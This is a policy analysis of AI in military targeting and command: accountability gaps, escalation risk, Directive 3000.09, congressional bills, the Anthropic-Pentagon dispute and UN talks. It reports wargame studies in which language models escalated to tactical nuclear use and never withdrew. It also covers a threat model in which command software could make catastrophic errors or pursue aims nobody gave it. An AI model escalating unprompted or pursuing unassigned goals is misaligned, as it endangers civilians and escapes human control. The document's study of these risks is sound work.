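Large staffs spread responsibility in this way long before they had AI, and armies responded by holding the commander responsible. AI mainly makes it harder to find out what happened. Human Rights Watch gives several reasons why users may be unable to understand a system's output. The model's reasoning may be unreadable, its data may be unknown, or the sensors and programs may affect one another in unexpected ways. The cause can also be secrecy, missing documents or poor training, which a defence ministry could address without any advance in AI.

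Poor records seem to be a problem. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when the Pentagon was asked about civilian deaths in Iraq in 2024, in strikes that had reportedly involved AI, it said it couldn't determine whether AI had played a part. If the military can't tell whether AI was involved, it will struggle to work out whether a model, a database or an officer caused a death. However, a military that wanted better accountability could get it from the same software, which can record who saw which recommendation and when, more than anyone can reconstruct from a telephone call.

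Supporters of the software share some of this concern. In Small Wars Journal (2026), the researcher Lushenko calls tools like Maven strong assets for national defence but says guidelines on who is accountable for their misuse are essential.

Amnesty International says in its statement that AI could make it impossible to attribute responsibility, yet it also demands that those who use AI to commit crimes face prosecution. These positions are compatible because people can deserve prosecution even if nobody could prove the case against them. One solution would be to decide in advance that the commander who authorises a system is responsible for its foreseeable errors, even if nobody can explain a particular error.

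That would be fair only if the commander knew how often the system fails, and Human Rights Watch argues that armies often don't. It says they are adopting AI faster than they can test it and are now testing it in combat. Simulations and trials give only a partial picture, and results from one war may not apply to the next. A detector tested on Ukrainian fields in winter, for example, might perform quite differently over an Iranian city. If an army had no reliable error rate for the new conditions, the decision to deploy the system there would matter most in assigning responsibility.

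### When two automated commands meet

Michael Klare has also warned that AI-governed systems could end up fighting one another. He most fears that super-intelligent machines would obliterate humanity in the process, but far less capable machines could also start a dangerous spiral.

In a hypothetical crisis, country A's software detects that country B has switched on several radars and moves A's missile launchers out of their bases as a precaution. B's software treats the movement as preparation for an attack and sends up aircraft. A's software responds to the aircraft. Each step could be reasonable given what the software has detected, even though neither government wanted a war.

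Whether an exchange escalates depends on how strongly each side reacts. If every response is 20 percent larger than the move before it, the tenth response is about six times as large as the first move, but if every response is 10 percent smaller, the tenth is only about a third as large. Speed determines how many responses occur before a leader can intervene. Ten responses take 20 minutes if each one takes two minutes. If staffs need six hours for each, ten responses take two and a half days, and somebody will probably call the other capital in that time.

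A spiral at that speed requires both sides to let software act under a standing authorisation or subject only to a human veto. No public evidence shows that any command system outside air defence works this way. Tech Policy Press mentions a recent US Navy test in which a rogue drone caused a tugboat to capsize, but that isn't an example of two commands provoking each other.

The usual reply is that a person can break the chain. Keating thinks that people who ask for a human in the loop have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a computerised warning system reported an American missile launch. Petrov believed, correctly, that the warning was false and did not alert his superiors. An officer who approves recommendations in 20 seconds has much less opportunity to do the same.

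### Wargames with language models

Language models that only advise people may also affect escalation. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a European policy paper from cep, cites emerging evidence that the most advanced models behave dangerously in simulated crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

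Older models showed a similar tendency in less extreme situations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model each run an imaginary country for 14 turns. All five models they tested escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict.

People also escalate in wargames, so these results need a human comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models' decisions with those of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The decisions were broadly similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them considerably.

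None of these experiments tested a system like Maven. The models played governments or their advisers, with no real army and no staff to argue with them. Models may also respond differently to a game than to a real crisis, or imitate the nuclear crises common in fiction. The 95 percent figure comes from one set of rules and three models, so it can't be used as the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike.

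Still, the models in Payne's games never withdrew, which matters for software that drafts options. A similar model might give a commander three courses of action that all involve attacking something, and a commander in a hurry might not ask why waiting isn't on the list. That could happen even if a person approves every order. A fairly easy way to reduce the risk would be to require the software to include at least one option that lowers tension.

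### Fewer people who could refuse

A person who carries out orders can refuse them. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) examines what happens when software replaces many such people. The essay comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

Armies depend on obedience, because thousands of people must act on one plan. But they leave a little room for independent judgement. A unit can question an order that makes no sense on the ground, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is clearly illegal. So if a general goes mad or a spy sends a false order, the damage doesn't automatically spread through the whole force.

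Software that always obeys would remove this protection. Torges describes the process as gradual, starting at the bottom. One pilot now directs a few autonomous drones in place of human wingmen who could have refused orders. Next, a lead drone receives a general task, such as suppressing the air defences in one area, and divides it among a swarm. Further systems could then direct several swarms, until a few people at the top control most of the force. Torges argues that the danger grows well before that point, because a handful of controllers is much easier to compromise than a thousand.

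Suppose an illegal order needs 20 officers to carry it out, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 64 percent. If software replaces 17 of them, that chance falls to about 14 percent. The real numbers would depend on whether officers influence one another and whether one refusal is enough to stop the order.

Torges names three ways concentrated control could go wrong. A foreign hacker could take it over, an insider could use it for a coup, or the software itself could make a catastrophic mistake or pursue aims that nobody gave it. Nuclear powers have faced a similar problem for decades because a few people control enormous force. Torges adapts three kinds of safeguard from these countries.

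- **Integrity of command** means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Each order carries a cryptographic proof of who sent it, and engineers harden the systems that transmit it against attack. This helps against a hacker but not against a coup, because an insider with real authority sends real orders.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one controller can reach. If ten control stations each direct 100 drones, a hacker who captures one station gets 100 drones and not 1,000. But if all ten run the same software with the same flaw, the hacker might capture them all, so Torges also wants to avoid a single shared vulnerability.
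- **Soundness of command** checks the order itself. Two or more authorities might have to agree before the force acts, or units further down might refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Torges expects commanders to welcome the first two, which protect their own control, and to resist the third, which limits it. The third is the one that would stop a coup. A well-meaning leader might still object that software could wrongly block a lawful order in an emergency. Whoever writes the rules for refusal also gains power over the force.

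Soldiers have carried out many illegal orders, so human refusal is an imperfect safeguard. Software that reliably rejected a few clearly defined illegal orders might do better than a frightened conscript. The essay suggests building refusal into the machines, so it doesn't argue against all automation.

Much of this is still in the future. TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026) quotes a prediction that "autonomous systems of autonomous systems" will begin to appear within four years. Maven, by contrast, sends its fire orders to human gun crews. But a crew that receives only coordinates can't recognise an illegal target, so its freedom to refuse may already be a weaker safeguard than it seems. Sending the crew an image and a short reason for the strike would restore some of that safeguard, but would take a little longer and slightly reduce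 secrecy.

### Dependence on a few companies

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, warned in March 2026 about the Pentagon's growing reliance on technology firms. In a separate explainer, it reports that much of the Pentagon's AI spending has gone to Palantir and Anduril. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons and related systems for 2026, and it spends up to $9 billion on data centres and computing.

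Public scrutiny weakens when two kinds of secrecy combine, not simply because contracts are large. A company can treat the way its software ranks targets as a trade secret, and the military can classify how it uses the software. An outsider who got past one barrier would still face the other. During the war with Iran, even leaders of the House defence committees didn't know how the military was using AI, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Representative Rob Wittman was still confident that there was a human in the loop. He may well have been right, but his confidence isn't much of a check if he doesn't know how the system is used.

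Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons shows how awkward the relationship between the military and its suppliers can become. The Pentagon said it had no plan to end human oversight but would not let a supplier set conditions, and it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It is reasonable to argue that an elected government, rather than a company, should decide how an army uses its tools, but that argument depends on the legislature knowing enough to hold the government to account, which is the problem NOTUS reported.

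Companies may also lose influence once they sign. The Amnesty International statement cites reports that Google and Amazon suspended their usual terms of service in contracts with the Israeli government. It also mentions an April 2026 letter in which more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work.

Google had left Project Maven eight years earlier, after thousands of employees threatened to resign, according to Truthdig. The project continued without it. This suggests the military could replace a supplier at that stage, which counts against the claim of dependence. Replacing Palantir now would be much harder, because more than 100,000 people use Maven and other systems exchange data with it.

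In the Pentagon's defence, technology firms can often build better software than a government office, and a government-built system can be just as secret as a commercial one. The Brennan Center itself accepts that AI may be useful for routine work such as predicting when weapons need repair. Contracts could give congressional auditors access to the software's settings and test results without revealing them to an enemy. They could also make it easier to move the data to a competing supplier, which would help address Torges' worry about a single shared vulnerability.

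### The case for faster command

The watchdogs' statements mostly leave out the harm that delay can cause. If an enemy rocket launcher fires on a base every ten minutes, the base will take about three salvos while a headquarters spends half an hour responding, but may take only one if the response needs five minutes. The people in the base would have good reason to want the faster system. As with air defence, this argument is strongest for targets that are about to fire or move.

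Other supporters worry about losing a whole war. Lee reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead." In *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, Goncharuk (2025) complains that Western armies are still arguing about what autonomy means while Russia and China build machines that can work without satellite navigation, data links or instructions. Torges accepts part of this argument, noting that once one side automates, its rivals may feel forced to do the same.

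Hill and Gerras (2024), in *Beyond Belief*, a series from the US Army War College, go much further. They want to develop "empowered" military AI, which would make lethal decisions independently. They acknowledge that this is frightening, and count eight of thirteen known "fear factors" in advanced AI, including lack of control and potential for catastrophe. But they think people confuse "we should not do it" with "we cannot do it". In their view, moral objections have rarely stopped armies from developing terrible weapons, and governing a weapon's use works better once the weapon has spread.

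Their historical claim has exceptions. Countries banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. If Torges is right, waiting until automated command has spread would be especially risky, because by then few people may be left who could refuse an order.

Faster targeting also doesn't guarantee victory. Arquilla argues that strategic air power, even with AI, failed yet again in the war on Iran. The case suggests that striking more targets sooner doesn't make up for not knowing which ones would end the war. Still, one war can't show that faster targeting is useless, and bombing campaigns disappointed their planners long before AI.

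Supporters also expect faster software to protect civilians. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* summarises proponents' claims that AI could give commanders a better picture of the situation and reduce their mental load. A commander with current data might see that a family has moved into a building, or have time to look for a smaller weapon. These benefits are plausible, and banning AI in targeting would mean giving them up. But there is little public evidence of them so far, and the Airwars investigation found no sign that Maven's image recognition had reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

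Whether the benefits appear depends on what commanders ask the software to do. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch says in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* that "a sole focus on achieving maximum lethality" is incompatible with protecting civilians. That is true of a sole focus, but an army can pursue both lethality and civilian protection if it gives civilian harm real weight when software ranks its options. Human Rights Watch wants states to specify in their doctrine how they will maintain their standard of civilian protection.

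Perry World House compares military AI with the aircraft autopilot. Early pilots had to work continuously to keep their aircraft stable, until hydraulics and then autopilots took over much of that physical effort and changed the pilot's role. The comparison suggests that automating war might make it safer, but airline autopilots earned their reputation for safety over millions of flights, with no enemy trying to deceive them and with public investigations after crashes. Command software has to work against opponents who will look for its weaknesses, and the Pentagon still hasn't published its investigation of the strike on the school in Minab.

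## Rules on human approval and the bodies that enforce them

The closest American equivalent to autopilot certification for military automation is Directive 3000.09, a Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons that dates from 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require anyone to approve each attack.

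*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who writes that the phrase calls for human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not for manual control. A person might study the area and deploy the weapon, which could then operate by itself. The directive therefore allows something close to a standing authorisation.

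### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Before the Pentagon formally develops a new autonomous weapon, three senior officials must approve it: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review comes before units receive the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The reviewers check that the weapon's design accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and that lawyers have assessed the weapon. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

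Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if they target equipment and not people. This exemption covers the main use of Aegis and Patriot. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that handles requests for review, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

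The directive does set strict requirements for the weapons it covers. The display must show operators clearly which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. A screen that looked the same whether the officer had to approve an order or only had a chance to veto it would break this rule. Commanders also can't modify a semi-autonomous weapon to operate autonomously without the approval required for an autonomous weapon. These rules would suit command software well, but they don't apply to it.

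### Whether it reaches command software

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems" and leaves the definition of a weapon system to the Pentagon's dictionary, which has long described one as a weapon together with the related equipment and people it needs to function. Maven could count as related equipment for an artillery battery, or as separate software that sends the battery messages. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have said publicly which it is.

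The table applies the 2023 text to four arrangements. The last column is an interpretation of the wording and not a Pentagon ruling.

| What the software does | Who fires | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends targets on a screen | People acting on separate orders | Outside the directive |
| Sends a fire order once an officer approves the target | A gun crew | Outside the directive, or a semi-autonomous weapon |
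| Sends a fire order whenever it detects a rocket launcher | A gun crew | Unclear |
| Fires whenever it detects a rocket launcher | Nobody | An autonomous weapon |

Maven sends orders to gun crews after a person approves them. The directive applies to Maven only if it is part of a weapon system. In that case Maven would be semi-autonomous, because that category explicitly includes software that cues potential targets and prioritises selected ones while an operator decides which to attack. It would have to meet the general rules on testing and displays, but would not need the senior review.

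The directive doesn't clearly cover a more troubling case, in which a commander tells software to attack any launcher in the valley, the software selects a target, and a crew loads and fires the gun. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage" targets without further intervention by an operator, but here the crew intervenes. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but here the software selected the target. The commander's order doesn't count as selecting one, because under the directive a type of target is too general. The arrangement therefore fits neither definition, although nobody who had seen the target approved the attack. No army is publicly known to work this way with ground targets, but the rule should be clear before one does.

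The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020 and reprinted in the directive, apply to the department's AI in general, including Maven. They require personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and the department to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. But they don't name anyone who must approve the software before officers use it on real targets.

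*Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, proposes that "autonomous weapon system" should cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons. This definition would settle the status of software that controls crewless launchers, but it wouldn't affect a headquarters where an officer approves each target in 20 seconds, because a human still intervenes. Bondar and Mande ask for clearer rules rather than a ban because they want the military to experiment with autonomy faster.

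Major Jason DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, sees a regulatory gap for AI in target development. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop asking whether a human is "in the loop" and require meaningful human control, which people can exercise at several stages. He gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, who is in the loop if the process includes steering but only on the loop if it means keeping a safe speed and distance. This approach suits command software better than a rule about the final approval because it can also cover whoever set the detection threshold months earlier.

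A narrower fix might be easier to adopt. The Pentagon could apply the directive's rules on testing and displays to any software that proposes targets or transmits attack orders, whoever fires the weapon. An officer would at least know whether the software was waiting for her approval, without requiring three senior officials to sign off on every update.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed national security memorandum NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes a sweeping revision of Biden-era limits on military AI.

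The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions, noting that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and the newer "agentic warfare". The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon met it. Members of the defence committees may know more than the public, because a law passed for 2024 entitles them to a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive.

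A revision could expand or reduce the directive's requirements. The memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command, and Bondar and Mande note that it also requires controllability, the ability to monitor a system's results and correct them. That requirement applies to AI systems as well as the munitions they direct, so a revised directive could extend to command software. It could also shorten the list of weapons that need senior review.

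### What the law of war asks

The law of war applies regardless of what the Pentagon calls its software. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out the law's rules on attacks. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts its basic duties as binding.

- **Distinction** allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one.
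- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates.
- **Precautions** include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

The protocol places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This phrase plainly refers to people, and it includes more of them than the officer who gives final approval. A program can supply information for the decision but can't owe a legal duty.

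A commander can satisfy the rules in advance, without a person approving each shot, if she has good reason to expect that everything the system attacks will be a lawful target. That is realistic for a ship that shoots down missiles over open sea. It is much harder in a town, where a truck that carried rockets in the morning may carry a family in the afternoon.

A commander may rely on software much as she relies on a scout's report, if doing so is reasonable given what she knows. Her reliance is easier to defend if tests show that the software is accurate in similar conditions. She has reason to check further if nobody has tested it in such conditions, or if it has displayed a warning that the intelligence is old. She is judged on the information she had or could feasibly have obtained, so an honest mistake isn't automatically a violation.

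Software can also obscure the facts that proportionality depends on. Suppose a building next to a rocket launcher is empty nine nights out of ten and has 30 people in it on the tenth. A dashboard might show only the average, three expected civilian deaths, and an officer could reasonably decide that three deaths are not excessive for this launcher. The average hides the one-in-ten chance that 30 people are inside. If a drone could check for lights and cars within a minute, the duty to take precautions would probably require that check before a strike.

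Whether harm is "excessive" is a value judgement that a program can't derive from data. A designer who sets a limit of three civilian deaths per launcher makes that judgement in advance for every launcher, even though one might be about to fire on a city and another might be broken down in a barn.

A state is also responsible for unlawful attacks its forces carry out using software, even if no individual had the knowledge or intent that a criminal conviction requires. Under the law, states should also review new weapons and any new "means or method of warfare" before using them. Lawyers disagree about whether this rule covers software that recommends targets, and the same uncertainty affects the directive.

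### The January 2026 strategy and the Anthropic dispute

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth changed the Pentagon's priorities with an AI strategy that called for adoption at "wartime speed". Basumallik and his colleagues quote its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want.

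This trade is sensible for software that orders spare parts, because a wrong delivery does little harm and the staff will notice it. It is difficult to assess for software that proposes targets, since the Pentagon hasn't published how often Maven is wrong. The strategy also set the terms for a confrontation with a supplier.

Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of Claude for certain kinds of surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused. The dispute became public in February and led to the six-month phase-out of Claude and the supply-chain risk label. Anthropic sued in March. If agencies kept to the schedule, they stopped using Claude around the end of August.

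Partly in response, the June memorandum urges closer work with AI companies that accept the Pentagon's demands, Freedberg reports. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the memorandum bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed. The ban protects a headquarters from losing its software during a battle, but it could also leave a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault able to act only by persuading the Pentagon to switch the model off.

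Like the directive, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons did not cap the number of proposed targets, so Claude could help Maven propose any number as long as officers approved each one. A supplier's contract is also an unreliable way to require human approval, because the requirement ends when the military changes supplier.

### Laws and bills in Congress

Congress has acted mostly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon or technology covered, and how long the waiver will probably last. Basumallik and his colleagues suggest that Congress should also require an update when a waiver runs longer than planned.

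The same act requires the first standard assessment of the Pentagon's major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Maven qualifies, with more than 100,000 users. Agent Network might not, at least while only a few command staffs use it, even though a small staff that chooses targets can do more damage than thousands of people writing reports. Congress also didn't specify how well a system must perform.

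The House and Senate versions of the 2027 act go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would put the directive's review process into law and require systems to let people "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic it uses to select targets.

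Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to a defense bill to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Most of the committee's language follows a separate bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but it also uses large parts of Kelly's.

"Ultimate human responsibility" could mean that a person controls the attack, or only that a person takes the blame for it. An officer who approves a target without checking it is responsible in the second sense. The requirement for records is more concrete and probably more useful. After a strike like the one in Minab, an investigator could use the records to see which database entry the software used, how old it was, and whether anyone dismissed a warning.

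The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility for force "involving autonomous systems or artificial intelligence-enabled systems" and include procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends an attack. This wording covers command software more clearly than the directive does, because a strike recommended by Maven involves an AI-enabled system. But it wouldn't guarantee that the person identified had the time or information to carry out that role.

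| Measure | Status | Does it cover command software? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of waivers (2026 act) | Law | Only if the software is part of a weapon system |
| Assessment of major AI systems (2026 act) | Law, due by January 2028 | Yes, with at least 500 users |
| House draft for 2027 | Full House passed its bill | Probably |
| Senate draft for 2027 | Committee approved it | Depends on which systems the final text covers |
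| Check of AI-generated targets against a non-AI source | House bill | Yes |
| Five-second minimum | Proposal by an advocacy group | Probably not while a person approves each target |

The full House and the Senate committee had passed the 2027 defense authorization bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the chambers' versions still differed in December. The provisions on human involvement come from the summer drafts, and negotiators may change or drop them.

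Outside groups wanted more safeguards. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell found that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians, and in October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still called for "robust guardrails".

S.4697, a stand-alone bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, defines an autonomous weapon as a weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. The directive's definition covers only weapons that both select and engage targets. Because the bill uses "or", it would also cover a weapon system that selects a target but waits for a person to fire. Even this broader definition applies only to weapon systems, so it might not cover Maven.

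The Senate draft bans the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. A 2024 White House framework, quoted by DiNapoli, partly covered such use by prohibiting AI meant to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the prohibition to advice on those decisions, which few other rules cover. It is uncertain whether that wording will last, because the June memorandum revised earlier limits.

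### The five-second minimum

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum, and defensive systems that must react immediately would be exempt. The rule would make human involvement the default and require justification for full autonomy.

The main advantage of a fixed number of seconds is that an inspector could check it in a system's log, whereas people can easily disagree about what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means.

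But five seconds is less time than the West Point cadets had to identify an aircraft, and a quarter of the time the Israeli officer spent on each target. At that rate, one person could review 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. Nobody could compare a database entry with a recent satellite image in five seconds, so the rule wouldn't have helped in Minab.

A minimum could also become the standard. A commander who gives officers ten seconds could say that they have twice what the law requires. ARI's five-second minimum makes more sense for a drone about to attack on its own than for a headquarters with time to plan. For planned targets, a rule about what the officer must see, such as a recent image and the date of the intelligence, would probably prevent more mistakes than any minimum time.

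### Who checks that the rules are followed

The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is best placed to find out whether these systems work. Under the directive, it sets standards for realistic tests of weapons with autonomous functions and judges whether the weapons it oversees meet them. The Senate draft would also have it confirm that the systems the bill covers work against enemies who adapt.

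The office is shrinking as this work grows. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 46 people, about half the previous number. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The House text from December (House Rules Committee, 2026) includes a section on the office's deputy directors and on access to its annual reports. Congress could learn a lot about command software from those reports, but only if the office has enough people to test the software.

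The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate whether units followed the rules, including after a strike. President Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025, along with those of many other agencies. The law lets the defense secretary stop an investigation that would require access to sensitive operational plans, which could easily include target lists from a current war. He has to give Congress his reasons.

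The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so it is more independent of the Pentagon. It can examine this kind of programme, as it did in April 2025 when it found that the military wasn't tracking progress on connected command, but it can only make recommendations.

Congress can withhold money, and it receives a growing number of reports. The 2025 act requires the Pentagon to report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and fields. These reports follow the directive's categories, so they may not cover Maven.

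The 2026 act required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April, but didn't require it to announce that it had done so. At the end of June, no public document showed whether the committee had been set up. Senator Jim Banks had written to Hegseth in March to ask for a briefing, which is often how Congress learns whether the Pentagon has complied.

Incident reports would give all of these bodies better evidence. The Senate draft would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and the House Armed Services Committee text lists a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship by American forces would be an obvious incident to report. With enough reports, and a count of how often people used each system, auditors could begin to estimate error rates, which nobody has published. Units would have to report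 their own mistakes, however, which they are more likely to do if a report doesn't end an officer's career.

### Geneva, Washington and Beijing

After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

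The talks are about weapons, so a system like Maven will probably stay outside them unless the experts define weapons unusually broadly. The talks could still affect such systems indirectly. If the text requires a person to understand a target before a weapon attacks it, armies would find it awkward to defend a lower standard for targets that software sends to a gun crew. A narrow text might instead let an army avoid the rules by leaving one person at the end of the process to fire the weapon.

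The American and Chinese statements of November 2026 sound broader. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

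Taken literally, Bessent's version covers command software, since choosing a target from a ranked list is a military decision made with AI. But a human can be "involved" while doing very little. An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds is involved, and so perhaps is a commander who switched the system on last week. China's "human control" could mean more, but the statement doesn't specify what the human has to do.

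In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Compliance would be hard to verify, and a similar promise about non-nuclear strikes would be even harder. Satellites can count missile launchers, but they can't show whether the software in a headquarters waits for an officer's approval.
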